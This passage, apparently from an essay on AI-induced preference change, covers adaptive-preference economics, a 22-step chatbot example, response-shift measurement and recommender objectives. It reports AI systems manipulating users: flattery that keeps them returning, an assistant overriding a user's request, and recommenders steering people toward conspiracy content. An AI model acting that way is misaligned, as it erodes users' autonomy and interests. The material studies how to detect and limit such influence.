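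Tomašev and colleagues simulate a related problem. Each person has an assistant that estimates their values, updating the estimate toward their current values by the same rule as the baselines in earlier sections. The assistant also pulls the person's values back toward its estimate. People use the assistant more when its estimate is close to their own values, whether or not those values still suit their circumstances. If circumstances change and both the values and the estimate fall behind, people keep using the assistant because it agrees with them. The researchers call this a trust trap.

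Suppose a person's values and her assistant's are 0.1 units apart, but both are about 1 unit away from the values that would serve her best. With the model's two sensitivity settings at 1, she uses the assistant with probability exp(−0.1²), or 99 percent of the time, but gets only about exp(−1²), or 37 percent, of the possible benefit. The numbers are invented, and the model assumes that agreement keeps people coming back. The Claude ratings give that assumption some support, since users often approved of conversations in which the assistant told them they were right.

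Nobody knows how many users eventually recognize this kind of influence. Sharma and colleagues could detect regret only when people expressed it in the conversation. Someone who recognized the problem and quietly stopped using Claude would look the same in their data as someone who never noticed it.

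## How a chain of accepted steps can end where the first judgment would have refused to go

Suppose Alice notices every change her assistant proposes, can refuse any of them, and accepts only those she prefers to what she has now. She can still end up in a situation she would have rejected at the start, because she judges each change by her preferences at the time, and those shift along the way. The settled region, where she can judge clearly by her values, has moved with her, so asking whether she approves of each step would not reveal a problem.

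Von Weizsäcker worked out when a chain of accepted steps can end where the first judgment would have refused to go, and how far such a chain can lead. He was writing about welfare economics and saw the result as good news. An early version, published in 1971, covered only two goods. Von Weizsäcker (2005), in *The Welfare Economics of Adaptive Preferences*, recalls that nobody followed it up because many theorists doubted the result would hold for more than two.

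### Preferences that settle on what a person has

Von Weizsäcker describes a person's circumstances as a basket, a list of the quantities of each good she consumes. If she keeps consuming the same basket x, her preferences gradually settle into what he calls the preferences induced by x, written ρ(x). In the simplest version of his theory, the "class-room model", preferences adjust fully after one period. In a more realistic version, they change continuously.

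Preferences are adaptive, in the economists' sense, if they meet this condition for any two baskets x and y:

If a person used to x prefers y to x, then a person used to y also prefers y to x.

Under von Weizsäcker's condition, someone who lives in Berlin but would rather live in Paris will still prefer Paris after moving there. Fixed preferences also meet the condition, so the theory includes them as a special case. Von Weizsäcker considers the condition closely related to what the philosopher Jon Elster called sour grapes, the tendency to think less of what one can't have, but it can hold even when nobody has restricted a person's options.

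The condition rules out regret about any single step. After Alice accepts a change and gets used to it, she will still prefer it to what she had just before. If a developer asks her about the latest change a month later, she will say it was a good one.

But the condition allows a person to prefer A when she is used to A and B when she is used to B. Economists have always hoped to improve things, so von Weizsäcker doesn't want to conclude that everyone should stay put. He asks whether she could gradually get from A to B, and whether she could gradually return. An improvement sequence is a chain of baskets in which a person prefers each basket to the one before, judging by the preferences that the earlier basket induced.

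### Why accepted steps don't lead in a circle

If an improvement sequence could return to its starting point, the person's acceptance of each step would mean little. Von Weizsäcker illustrates this with a man with anti-adaptive preferences, who values things more once he has given them up. He sells his piano for €500, finds he now values a piano at €700, and buys a similar one at that price. Then somebody gives him €200. He welcomed every step, but he is back where he began and someone else has made €200 at his expense. Von Weizsäcker thinks people this easy to exploit would learn from experience, or would have been less likely to survive during human evolution. That is one of his reasons for expecting real preferences to be adaptive.

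His Theorem 1 is that improvement sequences never circle back if preferences are adaptive and meet three further assumptions:

- Continuity: if a person prefers y to x, she still does after any small enough change in the baskets or in her preferences.
- Non-satiation: she always prefers a basket with more of everything.
- Regularity: an indifference curve joins baskets that a person likes equally. If two different sets of preferences each have an indifference curve through the same basket, the curves either coincide or meet only there.

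With more than two goods, regularity includes an extra condition. If a person can improve her situation by going from x to y and then to z, she must also be able to improve it by going from x to z through some mixture of the two.

The general proof is long, but von Weizsäcker gives a short one for the case where utility is cardinal, meaning that its numbers can be compared across different preferences. Let U(x; q) be the utility of basket x to someone with preferences q. He assumes that people get the most out of a basket once they are used to it, so U(x; ρ(x)) is at least as high as U(x; q) for any other q. Now take an improvement sequence x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on, up to x_T:

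U(x₀; ρ(x₀)) < U(x₁; ρ(x₀)) ≤ U(x₁; ρ(x₁)) < U(x₂; ρ(x₁)) ≤ … ≤ U(x_T; ρ(x_T))

Each "<" marks a step the person accepts, and each "≤" marks her getting used to the result. Utility rises at every step and never falls in between, so x_T can't be the same basket as x₀.

This argument works for any number of goods, but it puts the earlier and later person on a common scale. Carroll and colleagues objected to this when they discussed adding Bob's scores from before and after his conversion. The general theorem requires only the three assumptions and no common scale.

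Von Weizsäcker shows with an example that adaptive preferences alone aren't enough. There are only three baskets, and a person ranks them as follows.

| Used to | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | A | C |
| B | C | B | A |
| C | A | C | B |

These preferences are adaptive. For example, she prefers B to A when she is used to A, and still does when she is used to B. Yet she willingly moves from A to B, B to C, and C back to A. The theorem doesn't apply because it assumes quantities that vary continuously, and she has only three separate options.

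Many of the things an optimizer can change look more like these three baskets than like quantities of food. It isn't clear what "more of everything" would mean for political opinions or for a chatbot's manner. Where the assumptions fail, a person can approve of every change and still end up back where they started.

### What can be reached from where

Theorem 2 starts from the absence of circles. Suppose also that, with constant prices and a constant budget, a person's purchases always settle on the same basket in the long run, whatever she preferred at first. Von Weizsäcker proves that there is then a function V, which gives every basket a number, such that:

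V(y) > V(x) if and only if some improvement sequence leads from x to y.

V comes from what people buy in the long run. It looks like the utility function of a person with fixed preferences, but those people may never actually hold such preferences. When a good gets cheaper, they buy a little more of it, come to like it better, and so buy still more. V describes the preferences of an imaginary person who would go straight to the basket where this process ends.

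The proof also shows that preferences must be adaptive if sequences never circle, so the two properties are equivalent under von Weizsäcker's assumptions. In his British Academy lecture, he calls this equivalence the "Fundamental Theorem" of his work.

### An example with 22 steps

His 2013 paper includes a model with two goods that is simple enough to calculate with. The numbers below are a calculation from the model, and he didn't publish them. Suppose the goods are weekly hours with friends (x₁) and weekly hours talking with a chatbot (x₂). The cost of a basket is:

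g/x₁ + (1 − g)/x₂

Lower is better. The weight g, between 0 and 1, measures how much the person cares about time with friends. Habit sets g, so that g/(1 − g) equals the ratio of friend hours to chatbot hours she is used to. These exponents match an example in the paper, where a 1 percent change in the relative prices of two goods shifts the ratio of the quantities people buy by half a percent at first and 1 percent in the long run.

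Let A be 4 hours with friends and 1 with the chatbot, and let B be 1 hour with friends and 4.41 with the chatbot. Someone used to A has a ratio of 4 to 1, so g is 0.8. For her, A scores 0.8/4 + 0.2/1 = 0.40 and B scores 0.8/1 + 0.2/4.41 = 0.85, where lower is better. She would accept a jump to B only if both of its quantities were multiplied by about 2.1. Adding chatbot time alone would never be enough, because the single hour with friends contributes 0.8 to B's score, which is already twice A's total.

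Someone used to B has the opposite view. Her g is about 0.18, and she gives B a cost of 0.37 and A a cost of 0.86, so neither person would trade places with the other. (The 0.37 isn't comparable with the 0.40 above because the two numbers use different weights.)

In this model V is the square root of x₁ times x₂. It is 2 for A and 2.1 for B, so an improvement sequence leads from A to B and none leads back. To find one, note that someone used to x has g = x₁/(x₁ + x₂). Putting this into the cost formula shows that she accepts a move from x to y exactly when:

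x₁/y₁ + x₂/y₂ < 2

The same change can be split into 22 equal proportional steps, with her preferences adapting fully after each one. Each step cuts her time with friends by 6.1 percent and raises her time with the chatbot by 7.0 percent. The sum is 1.0650 + 0.9348 = 1.9998, just under 2, so she accepts every step. With 21 steps, the sum would be just over 2, and she would refuse the first.

| Steps taken | Hours with friends | Hours with chatbot | V | Cost to someone still used to A |
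|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 1.00 | 2.000 | 0.4000 |
| 1 | 3.76 | 1.07 | 2.004 | 0.39996 |
| 2 | 3.53 | 1.14 | 2.009 | 0.4016 |
| 11 | 2.00 | 2.10 | 2.049 | 0.495 |
| 22 | 1.00 | 4.41 | 2.100 | 0.845 |

By her original preferences, only the first step makes her better off. The second leaves her worse off than she was at A, and by the end she is more than twice as badly off as she was there. She accepts the later steps because she no longer judges by those preferences.

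She also needs much less inducement to move in steps than in a single jump. Suppose the destination is the mirror image of A, with 1 hour with friends and 4 with the chatbot, which has the same V as A. The next table gives the smallest amount that must be added to both quantities for her to accept every step, if the steps are equal.

| Number of steps | Extra needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 113 percent |
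| 2 | 56 percent |
| 5 | 21 percent |
| 10 | 10 percent |
| 100 | 1 percent |

Beyond the first few steps, the extra is roughly 96 percent divided by the number of steps. An optimizer that would have to more than double the offer to win her over at once can do it with an extra of only about 1 percent if it has time for a hundred steps.

So, at least in the model, the region where a person's preferences are settled can move with her. The model makes this easy by assuming that she has clear preferences wherever she goes, but real people's newly formed preferences may be weak.

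### Whoever chooses the steps chooses the direction

V limits where a person can end up, but whoever proposes the steps can still choose among many destinations. Let C be 17.64 hours with friends and a quarter of an hour with the chatbot. V is also 2.1 at C, and swapping the two goods in the same arithmetic gives a path from A to C in 22 accepted steps. One company could therefore lead Alice to B and another could lead her to C. In either place, she would prefer what she had to what the other company offered, and she would have approved of every step that led there.

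The destinations can also be extreme. With 120 equal steps, she would accept a move from A to six minutes a week with friends and 45 hours with the chatbot, where V is 2.12. The optimizer can change one good by any amount if it has enough of the other to offer.

An optimizer can't take Alice to a basket with less of everything, because V would be lower there. It also can't take her back from B to exactly A. She would go back willingly only if A came with something extra, such as half an hour more with friends each week, which would raise V to 2.12. A chain of accepted steps is therefore hard to undo, and people who decide on reflection that B was a mistake can't count on a series of votes to return them to A.

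Even the limit set by V depends on people refusing every step that makes things worse, however slightly. In the 22-step example, each step lowers her cost by less than 0.01 percent, which nobody could feel. Someone who can't notice so small a gain would also miss an equally small loss. If she overlooks a loss of 1 percent of both goods at each step, after 100 steps she has 37 percent of what she started with, and V has fallen in proportion. The earlier calculations of tolerated drift describe this kind of decline, which people fail to object to, whereas in an improvement sequence people prefer every step.

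### Why von Weizsäcker calls this progress

To get from V to a judgment about welfare, von Weizsäcker adds the Improvement Axiom. According to the axiom, people who can either keep the same basket forever or follow an improvement sequence that starts from it will choose the sequence, provided they expect it won't circle back. They know their preferences will change along the way, though they may not know how. He considers the axiom a weak assumption, since people generally want improvement even when they realize it will change what they want.

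With the axiom, he can call B superior to A even though a person used to A would refuse to move directly from A to B. Economists can then still speak of progress when preferences change, and he thinks they can do so without deciding for people which goods are worth having.

He also concludes that a society that decided everything by majority vote would stagnate, because people's attachment to what they have makes majorities cautious. His third theorem gives conditions under which people who want a project, such as a new bridge or product, are also glad of it afterward. But they would turn down many other projects that they would later have been glad of.

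Von Weizsäcker thinks markets get around this through "preference entrepreneurs", people who launch something most of the public would have rejected, expecting the public to want it once it exists. His example is Steve Jobs at Apple. He also mentions the Prussian kings, who had to push or force their subjects to eat potatoes, which the subjects later preferred to other staple foods. In his 2024 book, *Freedom and Adaptive Preferences*, he still defends the theory as a foundation for a society of free citizens.

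A preference entrepreneur acts against people's present judgment and relies entirely on their later judgment, whereas people led along an improvement sequence agree to each step beforehand. Customers could still refuse to buy an iPhone, but the Prussian subjects had less choice. The assistant that ignored Alice's request to help her eat well was a preference entrepreneur in this sense. A later section covers whether her eventual approval justifies what it did.

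Von Weizsäcker doesn't approve of every change in preferences. He considers cases where a person with a fixed budget could settle at either of two points, one with a higher V than the other. A smoker may be stuck at the lower point because reaching the higher one takes more willpower than she has. He suggests that advertising may be illegitimate if it keeps people at the lower point when they would otherwise have settled at the higher one. This test would rule out some harmful influence, but it would allow an optimizer to lead Alice from A to B, because B has the higher V.

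### Objections to ranking situations by V

The economist Christoph Vanberg makes the most direct criticism in *Adaptive Preferences, Normative Individualism, and Individual Liberty*. If B is truly better than A, a person at A who refuses to jump to B is wrong about her own interests. A policymaker who accepts the ranking could therefore force her to jump, as a parent makes a child practice the piano. Von Weizsäcker wanted a theory of freedom, but Vanberg thinks using it this way would justify coercion.

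Vanberg also doubts the Improvement Axiom, which is plausible for someone learning to enjoy the piano but much less so for someone acquiring a taste for alcohol or tobacco. Many people would refuse the whole sequence of cigarettes if they saw it in advance, even though a smoker may want each one more than the last and her preferences may be adaptive in the way the theory requires.

In the 22-step example, if Alice at A could see all the steps and judged the destination by her present preferences, she would decline to start because her cost would rise from 0.40 to 0.85. Under the axiom, she would agree to go. Von Weizsäcker can reply that people are poor forecasters of their own preferences and so can't judge the destination well from A. That is often true, but it is as much a reason for caution as for going ahead. Poor forecasting on her part also gives an advantage to an optimizer that can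 forecast her preferences better than she can.

The axiom also doesn't establish the ranking on its own, because it is about choices between whole sequences, while V ranks single baskets. Vanberg points out that getting from one to the other requires assuming that the end of a sequence people prefer is better than its beginning, even if they would deny it at the beginning. Someone might enjoy a journey for its steady improvements without thinking that its last stop is better than home.

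Christoph Vanberg also borrows a distinction from the economist Viktor Vanberg. Respect for individuals could mean serving their true interests, which requires a ranking of outcomes, or letting them choose, which requires no ranking. Christoph Vanberg argues that if von Weizsäcker cares about choice, he doesn't need V, and it makes no difference whether preferences are adaptive.

That reply works against a planner who wants to force the jump, but not against an optimizer that proposes steps. Alice chooses freely 22 times, so someone who cares only about choice has no objection to where she ends up, even though the optimizer picked the options. *Endogenous preferences*, an article in *Constitutional Political Economy*, comes closer to this problem. It criticizes von Weizsäcker for concentrating on external conditions, especially competition among those who influence people, and neglecting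 the inner abilities people need to make up their own minds. It argues that people need both the freedom to satisfy their preferences as they evolve and the freedom to reflect critically on them. Alice has the first freedom at every step, but she might stop if she also reflected on where the steps were leading.

### What keeps the region from moving

The calculation assumes that Alice adapts completely after every step. If she adapts more slowly, the optimizer mainly needs more steps. For example, if her habits close only half of the gap to her current basket between steps, measured in logarithms, leading her from A to B takes at least 64 steps instead of 22.

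Permanently incomplete adaptation is a more serious obstacle. Suppose that, however long Alice lives with a new basket, she gives a tenth of the weight to the ratio she started with and nine-tenths to the ratio she has now, again in logarithms. Then no chain of accepted steps, however long, leads from A to B. But the optimizer can make B reachable by adding just six minutes a week with friends to it.

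Her old standard protects her much better against extreme changes. If she adapts completely, she can be led to accept a week with only six minutes with friends, as long as it includes more than 40 hours with the chatbot. If she keeps a tenth of her old standard, she would need about 368 hours with the chatbot, and a week has only 168. Research on adaptation gives some reason to expect that people keep part of their old standard, since those who lost their jobs or became disabled often didn't return to their earlier satisfaction even after years. But that research measured how people felt, not what they would choose, so it can't be used to estimate how much of her old standard she would keep.

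Some values may not follow habit. In von Weizsäcker's theory, people come to prefer whatever they consume. Vanberg objects that habits often depend on rewards, so people may not form a habit of doing something unpleasant or harmful. A person who loses time with friends, for example, may stay lonely however long the loss lasts, and would then keep refusing further losses. Von Weizsäcker also discusses things that people want less after having had them, as when someone who has eaten meat for several days wants fish. He answers that such cycles disappear when averaged over a long enough period. That is reasonable for meals, but less obviously so for boredom with a way of life.

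Remembering the facts about her old life doesn't stop Alice from accepting the next step. Suppose that at B she remembers A perfectly. She compares the two by her present preferences, finds that A would have a cost of 0.86, against 0.37 for B, and is glad she moved. To be protected, she would have to remember that at A she would have refused B, and give that judgment some weight in her decision. A written promise to herself could do this, much as her original request to her assistant was meant to.

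Practical barriers can also keep people where they are. Von Weizsäcker notes that the path to a place with a higher V may at first cost more than people can afford. In his lecture, he says that people in Britain, Germany and Switzerland complain about their own health systems, yet he believes that large majorities in each country would vote against adopting either of the others. He suspects that a chain of improvements could lead from one system to another, but the early steps would cost extra, and politicians usually demand that health reforms save money. He attributes the stability of languages and religions to a similar attachment to what people have. These examples suggest that real societies often stay where they are even when they could reach a better place, though an optimizer with a large budget could pay for the early steps.

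People also differ in how far they adapt. Someone who never adapts would accept the first of the 22 steps but refuse the second, because by her preferences it leaves her worse off than at A. If every step needs everyone's agreement, one such person can stop the chain. Under majority rule, nine people who adapt will outvote her at every later step, and after the last she will have a basket that costs her more than twice what A did. The engineers who opposed *Challenger*'s last launch were in a similar position, though they had no vote.

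Newcomers can slow a chain down or help it along. An adult who arrives from a place like A will find B strange and may refuse the next step, at least until she gets used to it. If people also imitate one another's tastes, as von Weizsäcker thinks, she may adapt faster among neighbors who already like B. A child who grows up with B has no earlier standard, so the next chain can start from B through generational amnesia.

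## How to detect a shift in the people who judge

Alice approved of all 22 steps from A to B, so counting her approvals would not reveal that she had changed. To measure a shift in the people who judge, researchers need an anchor, something they hold fixed while the rest changes. The simplest anchor is an item that the same people judge more than once.

Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) used such an item in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* to check whether an AI system had improved. For 63 scientists at Duke University, the system generated pools of 100 research ideas tailored to their fields, and each scientist rated six of them from 0 (poor) to 10 (great). The researchers tuned the system's selection method to these ratings, again chose six ideas from the same pool, and asked the scientists to rate them. The median gap between rounds was 23 days. The average rating rose by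 0.29 points, which many studies would have reported as progress without checking further.

But in both rounds the scientists had also rated a control, an idea from a published paper close to their own field. The researchers rewrote it in the same format as the AI's ideas and told nobody it would reappear. The control's average rating rose by 0.44 points, although its text had not changed. Subtracting each scientist's change on the control from their change on the AI ideas leaves an average change of −0.16 points, so the improvement disappears.

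Zhang and colleagues conclude that the gains from tuning were transient, which is a stronger claim than their data support. The control's rise was not statistically significant (P = 0.121; 95 percent confidence interval −0.12 to 1.01). The interval for the corrected gain, −0.77 to 0.45, includes the original gain of 0.29. The scientists' standards may have moved, or the control may have risen by chance. Either way, a rise of 0.29 is poor evidence that a system improved when an unchanged idea's score can rise by more.

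Much of the uncertainty comes from using only one control per person. A scientist's two ratings of the same idea agreed only moderately, and one person's rating would have to change by about 4.4 points to be confidently distinguished from noise. If most of the variation is noise of this kind, four controls per person would roughly halve the width of the interval, and an average rise of 0.44 would then be clearly distinguishable from noise. But the survey already took 20 to 30 minutes, and more items would have tired people.

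The subtraction also assumes that whatever moved the scientists affected both kinds of idea equally. They rated the human-written ideas much higher than the AI's, and reading more of the AI's ideas may have made them appreciate a good human one. If so, subtracting the control's rise would hide a real gain. In a separate group, 24 researchers rated the same seven ideas in both rounds, and their ratings rose by only 0.13 points on average. This suggests that repeating the survey doesn't by itself raise ratings much, although the interval (−0.24 to 0.51) includes 0.44.

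The scientists seem to have kept the same priorities, since the researchers found no significant change in how much originality, clarity and six other qualities counted toward the overall rating. If anything changed, it was how generously the scientists scored.

### Changed scales, priorities and meanings

Health researchers have studied this kind of problem, which they call response shift, for decades. *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* (Vanier, Oort and colleagues, 2021) traces the term to a 1979 paper by Howard and colleagues about a program meant to make people less dogmatic. Participants rated themselves as more dogmatic after the program than before it, but said in interviews that it had helped. Howard and colleagues suspected the participants had changed their idea of how dogmatic a person must be to deserve a high score.

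Researchers now distinguish three changes that can alter a person's answers:

- Recalibration is a change in the scale. Someone rates her back pain 5 out of 10, then has a kidney stone and learns what terrible pain is like. She now rates the same back pain 3.
- Reprioritization is a change in what matters. After a car crash leaves a man with limited movement, friendships may count for more in his quality of life and physical abilities for less.
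- Reconceptualization is a change in meaning. After a depression, someone may count exhaustion as part of mental health, having thought of it before as purely physical.

An average satisfaction score can rise because patients have new priorities or because they have recalibrated their ratings. The change in priorities is the one that matters for endorsement, since a recalibrated patient can value everything as she did before and just report it differently.

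Howard and colleagues proposed the then-test to deal with changed scales. People rate their state before an intervention. Afterward, they rate their present state and re-rate their earlier state as they now see it. The two later ratings presumably use the same scale, so the difference between them should show the real change. The difference between the original and new ratings of the earlier state should show how far the scale has moved.

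Marmura, Getgood and Bryant (2026), in *Does Recalibration Response Shift Alter Perceived Treatment Effects in Patient-Reported Outcomes*, used the then-test with 171 patients who had surgery to rebuild a knee ligament. Before surgery, the patients scored their symptoms at an average of 64 out of 100, where 100 is best. Two years later the average was 82, but the patients now rated their pre-surgery symptoms at only 47. The ordinary calculation gives an improvement of about 17 points, and the then-test gives about 34. Across all the questionnaires, the shift ranged from 3 to 18 points.

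The then-test works only if people remember the past accurately. A patient who believes that surgery helped may infer that her knee was terrible before, much as former colostomy patients seem to have reconstructed their earlier lives from a theory. Present distress can also distort memory. *Conventional and retrospective change in health-related quality of life of trauma patients* reports that people with more symptoms of post-traumatic stress recalled their earlier health as worse than they had rated it at the time. *Using a retrospective pretest instead of a conventional pretest is replacing biases*, a study of how people arrive at then-test answers, concludes that the then-test replaces some biases with others. Marmura and colleagues acknowledge that their figures probably mix changes of perspective with errors of memory, and that no valid method separates the two.

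Averages can also hide shifts in opposite directions. One year after surgery, 32 percent of the knee patients rated their earlier ability at sports at least 10 points lower than they had at the time, and 27 percent rated it at least 10 points higher. The shifts nearly canceled out, leaving an average of 3 points that could have been due to chance. Some of the individual differences must be noise too, since people rarely answer a long questionnaire the same way twice.

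Sébille, Lix and colleagues (2021), in *Critical examination of current response shift methods*, compared 11 methods and found no single best one. Most of them look for a mismatch between a change in scores and a change in what the scores should measure, which can have ordinary causes. If patients rate their worst pain lower than before but their general pain the same, they may have got used to pain, or they may have taken painkillers that work only on the worst of it.

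### Asking about people who don't change

Some survey answers can be checked against outside evidence. *Anchoring Vignettes* (2009), a guide for survey researchers, gives the examples of checking reported voting against public records and health ratings against medical tests. No record can show how satisfied someone ought to be. As a substitute, *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (King, Murray and colleagues, 2004) proposes asking respondents to rate both themselves and hypothetical people, described in short vignettes, on the same scale. Because the vignettes stay the same, differences in how respondents rate the people in them should reflect differences in how respondents use the scale.

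Suppose a questionnaire describes Maria, who is tired by noon and takes the elevator to avoid a single flight of stairs. Alice rates Maria's energy at 3 out of 10 and her own at 6. A year later, she rates both at 6. Her own score hasn't changed, so a developer who looked only at that score would see no problem. But she now rates herself level with someone she used to place three points below her, which suggests that her energy has fallen and her scale has shifted enough to keep her score the same.

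Researchers can make this correction without assuming that the points on the scale are evenly spaced, by recording only whether a person rates herself below, level with or above each vignette. *Bonding, Bridging, and Linking Social Capital and Self-Rated Health among Chinese Adults* used two vignettes, which gave five possible positions.

The method assumes that people apply the same standard to themselves as to the person in the vignette, and that they all understand the vignette as describing the same condition. *Use of anchoring vignettes to evaluate health reporting behavior* tested both assumptions with older adults in eight countries in Africa and Asia, and found that both failed in comparisons between countries. Comparing a person with her earlier self avoids some of this problem. *Testing the construct validity of a health transition question* compared the same patients' vignette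 ratings at different times and found little change, which suggests that no large response shift had occurred.

But an optimizer may change how people understand the vignette itself. *Reporting heterogeneity in the associations between personality and health problems* notes that people who have had a health problem may rate a vignette about it differently from people who haven't. After a year of fatigue, Alice may give Maria's vignette a higher rating because she has learned to picture Maria's life more accurately, or because she has come to care less about energy. The new rating shows that something about Alice has changed, but it can't show which of these happened.

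### Old verdicts and people who weren't exposed

A written record of what people once thought doesn't depend on memory. In an earlier study, Marmura's team asked knee patients to recall their condition before surgery, then showed them the scores they had given at the time. The patients didn't treat the old scores as the truth. They said their frame of reference had changed, and described giving sport a different priority or redefining quality of life. Marmura and colleagues take this as evidence that faulty memory wasn't the main cause of the shift. That is plausible, but people who have just learned that their answers conflict have a reason to look for an explanation that makes both answers sensible.

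An archived rating doesn't record what the rater meant by the number. Archived choices between definite options avoid this problem because they don't depend on a rating scale. If Alice once chose A over B from a written description and now chooses B from the same description, her two answers conflict.

Developers can extend such an archive by training a model on a person's old choices and freezing it. Keswani and colleagues did this with the kidney decisions described earlier, training a model on each participant's answers from one session and testing it on later ones. For the 153 participants whose answers and apparent decision rules were both relatively unstable, the models' errors grew significantly with the number of questions since training in three of four comparisons. This growth in errors is a sign that a person's judgments have changed since the archived choices. But the models were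 also worst at predicting these participants in the first place, with error rates about 16 percentage points higher than for the most stable group, so frozen models are least reliable for the very people whose changes developers most need to measure.

None of this shows what caused a shift. People also change because they get older, read the news or have children. To separate these influences from the system's, researchers need a comparison group that didn't use the system over the same period. The experiment on X had such groups because the researchers assigned the feeds at random. The study of scientific ideas had no group that kept receiving ideas from the untuned system. Zhang and colleagues suggest adding one, along with a group whose system the researchers deliberately tune the wrong way. If ratings rose equally in all the groups, the tuning couldn't have caused the rise.

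Unexposed people become hard to find once a system is popular, and those who avoid it may be unusual. The system may also reach them indirectly, through what other people post. A gap between exposed and unexposed judges is evidence that the system changed someone's judgment, but the unexposed group may be mistaken, like the healthy people who misjudged life on dialysis.

### Anchoring the objective to earlier preferences

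Developers could also anchor the score that a system maximizes to the judgments of someone the system can't change. Carroll and colleagues consider objectives of this kind. The real-time objective, by contrast, rewarded converting Bob into a conspiracy theorist because Bob did most of the scoring after he had been converted.

The initial-reward objective judges every step by the preferences the person had at the start, θ₀:

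U = Σ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θ₀)

If Bob begins in his natural state, the best policy is to leave him alone, because converting him later cannot raise the score. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the developers learn his preferences, the best policy is to show him conspiracy theories forever. Even if he recovered and wanted them to stop, the system would score higher by converting him back. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Their more ordinary example is a therapy chatbot whose user, Charlie, starts out endorsing his unhealthy patterns of thought. A chatbot trained on those preferences would encourage the patterns, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. Asking Charlie again every month might not help, because if the chatbot has kept his views from changing, he may give the same answer.

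Scoring a system by people's initial preferences doesn't guarantee that it will leave them as they are. In a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, but becoming one would make him hate it. A system that scores by his initial preferences will push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he rates every step at −10 once he is a poet. The system changes him because his initial preferences were about how his life should go, and satisfying them changes what he wants.

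### Estimating who people would have become

People's preferences change even without AI, and an anchor could allow for that. The natural-shifts objective scores each step by the preferences the person would have had by then if the system had done nothing. Charlie's chatbot would then have no incentive to hold him to beliefs he would have outgrown on his own. But nobody can observe how Charlie would have changed if he had never used the chatbot.

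Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tried to estimate such a path for users of a recommender. Their method has four steps:

1. Collect histories of what earlier recommenders showed people and what they chose.
2. Train a model to infer each person's changing preferences from the history and use them to predict the next choice. This requires an assumption about how preferences turn into choices.
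3. Simulate how the same people's preferences would develop under a new recommender, before anyone deploys it.
4. Simulate them again under a recommender that picks items at random, and treat the result as their natural development.

Ideally, the researchers would know how preferences develop in someone who can see all the content and has full control over what to watch. No such person exists, so they use the random recommender as a substitute for having no recommender.

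They tested the method on simulated users, whose true preferences they could look up. One recommender maximized immediate engagement, another planned ahead, and a third planned ahead with a penalized objective. The penalized objective summed how much users would value their chosen items under their current, initial and natural preferences. The table shows how the three systems did by each standard.

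| Preferences used to judge | Immediate engagement | Planning ahead | Planning ahead, penalized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Natural | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The unpenalized planner looks best when judged by users' current preferences. But it drove users toward a narrow range of preferences, and what they ended up choosing had negative value by the preferences they started with or would have developed naturally. The penalized planner did far better by both standards but got about 30 percent less engagement. The researchers trained it on these same measures, so its high scores aren't independent evidence that it was good for users. The scores do show that, at least in this simulation, a system can hold people's interest without shifting their preferences as much.

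These figures come from the users' true preferences, which a real company wouldn't have. Using only the learned model, the researchers estimated the unpenalized planner's value, judged by natural preferences, at 2.05, when it was actually −1.09. The estimates still ranked the penalized system above the unpenalized one, so they would have helped a company choose between the two. But a company that looked at the unpenalized planner alone would have wrongly concluded that it was harmless. Real people's preferences probably change in more complicated ways than the simulated users' did, which would make them harder to estimate.

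A random feed also differs from what people would see without a recommender, when they would choose from what friends mention or what they search for. A random selection from a platform's catalog still reflects what creators made to please the old algorithm. For chatbots, it's unclear what the equivalent of a random feed would be. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) describes a similar difficulty with attributing people's actions to AI advertising, which requires estimating what they would otherwise have done. Limits on collecting private data make that harder to estimate.

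Kanwal and Tran propose using a comparison path to set limits on influence. Developers would choose a baseline policy, measure how far people's preferences diverge from where that policy would have taken them, and cap both the total divergence and the largest shift in any one step. The cap on the total is essential because Alice's 22 steps were all small, so a limit on single steps might have allowed every one of them. Where preferences can't be observed directly, Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing what people choose in a fixed situation. This would also have answered the question the Netflix experiment left open, because when the menus are identical, they can't explain a difference in choices.

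### Giving every possible self a veto

Carroll and colleagues also propose an objective, ParetoUD, that doesn't require choosing one set of preferences as the judge. UD stands for unambiguous desirability. A policy π passes this test if every cognitive state θ that the person could reach prefers it to inaction:

EU(π; θ) ≥ EU(inaction; θ), for every reachable θ

EU(π; θ) is the total score that someone in state θ would expect to give everything that happens under π. Among the policies that pass, the system must choose one that is Pareto efficient, meaning that no other passing policy is better for one state without being worse for another. A math tutor could pass, and so be allowed to change a pupil who finds algebra dull, if both she and the pupil she might become prefer the lessons to no lessons.

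The drawback of ParetoUD is that one objection is enough to rule out a policy. Bob's natural self would always rather be left alone, so any policy that shows him even one conspiracy theory fails the test, and only inaction passes. Diana's scores match Bob's, so the same test that protects him also stops her AI trainer from getting her off the couch.

The rule also gives a veto to selves who may never exist, because a state counts as reachable if some policy could produce it, whether or not the system would ever follow that policy. If an assistant could turn Alice into someone who detests vegetables, that possible Alice could veto today's recipes. A more persuasive system can reach more states, so the rule will tend to forbid more as systems become more capable.

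The three anchors are easiest to tell apart when Bob has changed before the system arrives. The table gives the best policy under each objective, worked out from the definitions and Bob's scores.

| Objective | Bob starts in his natural state | Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist |
|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | Leave him alone | Show him conspiracy theories at every step |
| Natural shifts | Leave him alone | Show him one more, then stop |
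| ParetoUD | Leave him alone | Stop at once |

Under natural shifts, the converted Bob judges only the first step, because he would have recovered by the second if left alone. That works out well for him, but if he would have stayed a conspiracy theorist without the system, the system would keep supplying him with conspiracy content under this objective too. The objective also excludes helping people become better than they would have been, which is the purpose of a good teacher or therapist. Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives and found that each either risked undesirable influence or was too cautious to be practical.

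### Noise, learning or distortion

None of these methods shows what kind of change it has detected. Keswani and colleagues tried to find out for the kidney decisions by fitting a separate decision rule to each participant's answers in each session. Over time, the 147 people in the most stable group relied on fewer features of the patients and gave more weight to the one that mattered most to them. Their choices fit two explanations. They may have been getting tired and taking shortcuts, in which case an AI should follow their earlier, more careful answers, or they may have worked out what they cared about, in which case it should follow the later ones.

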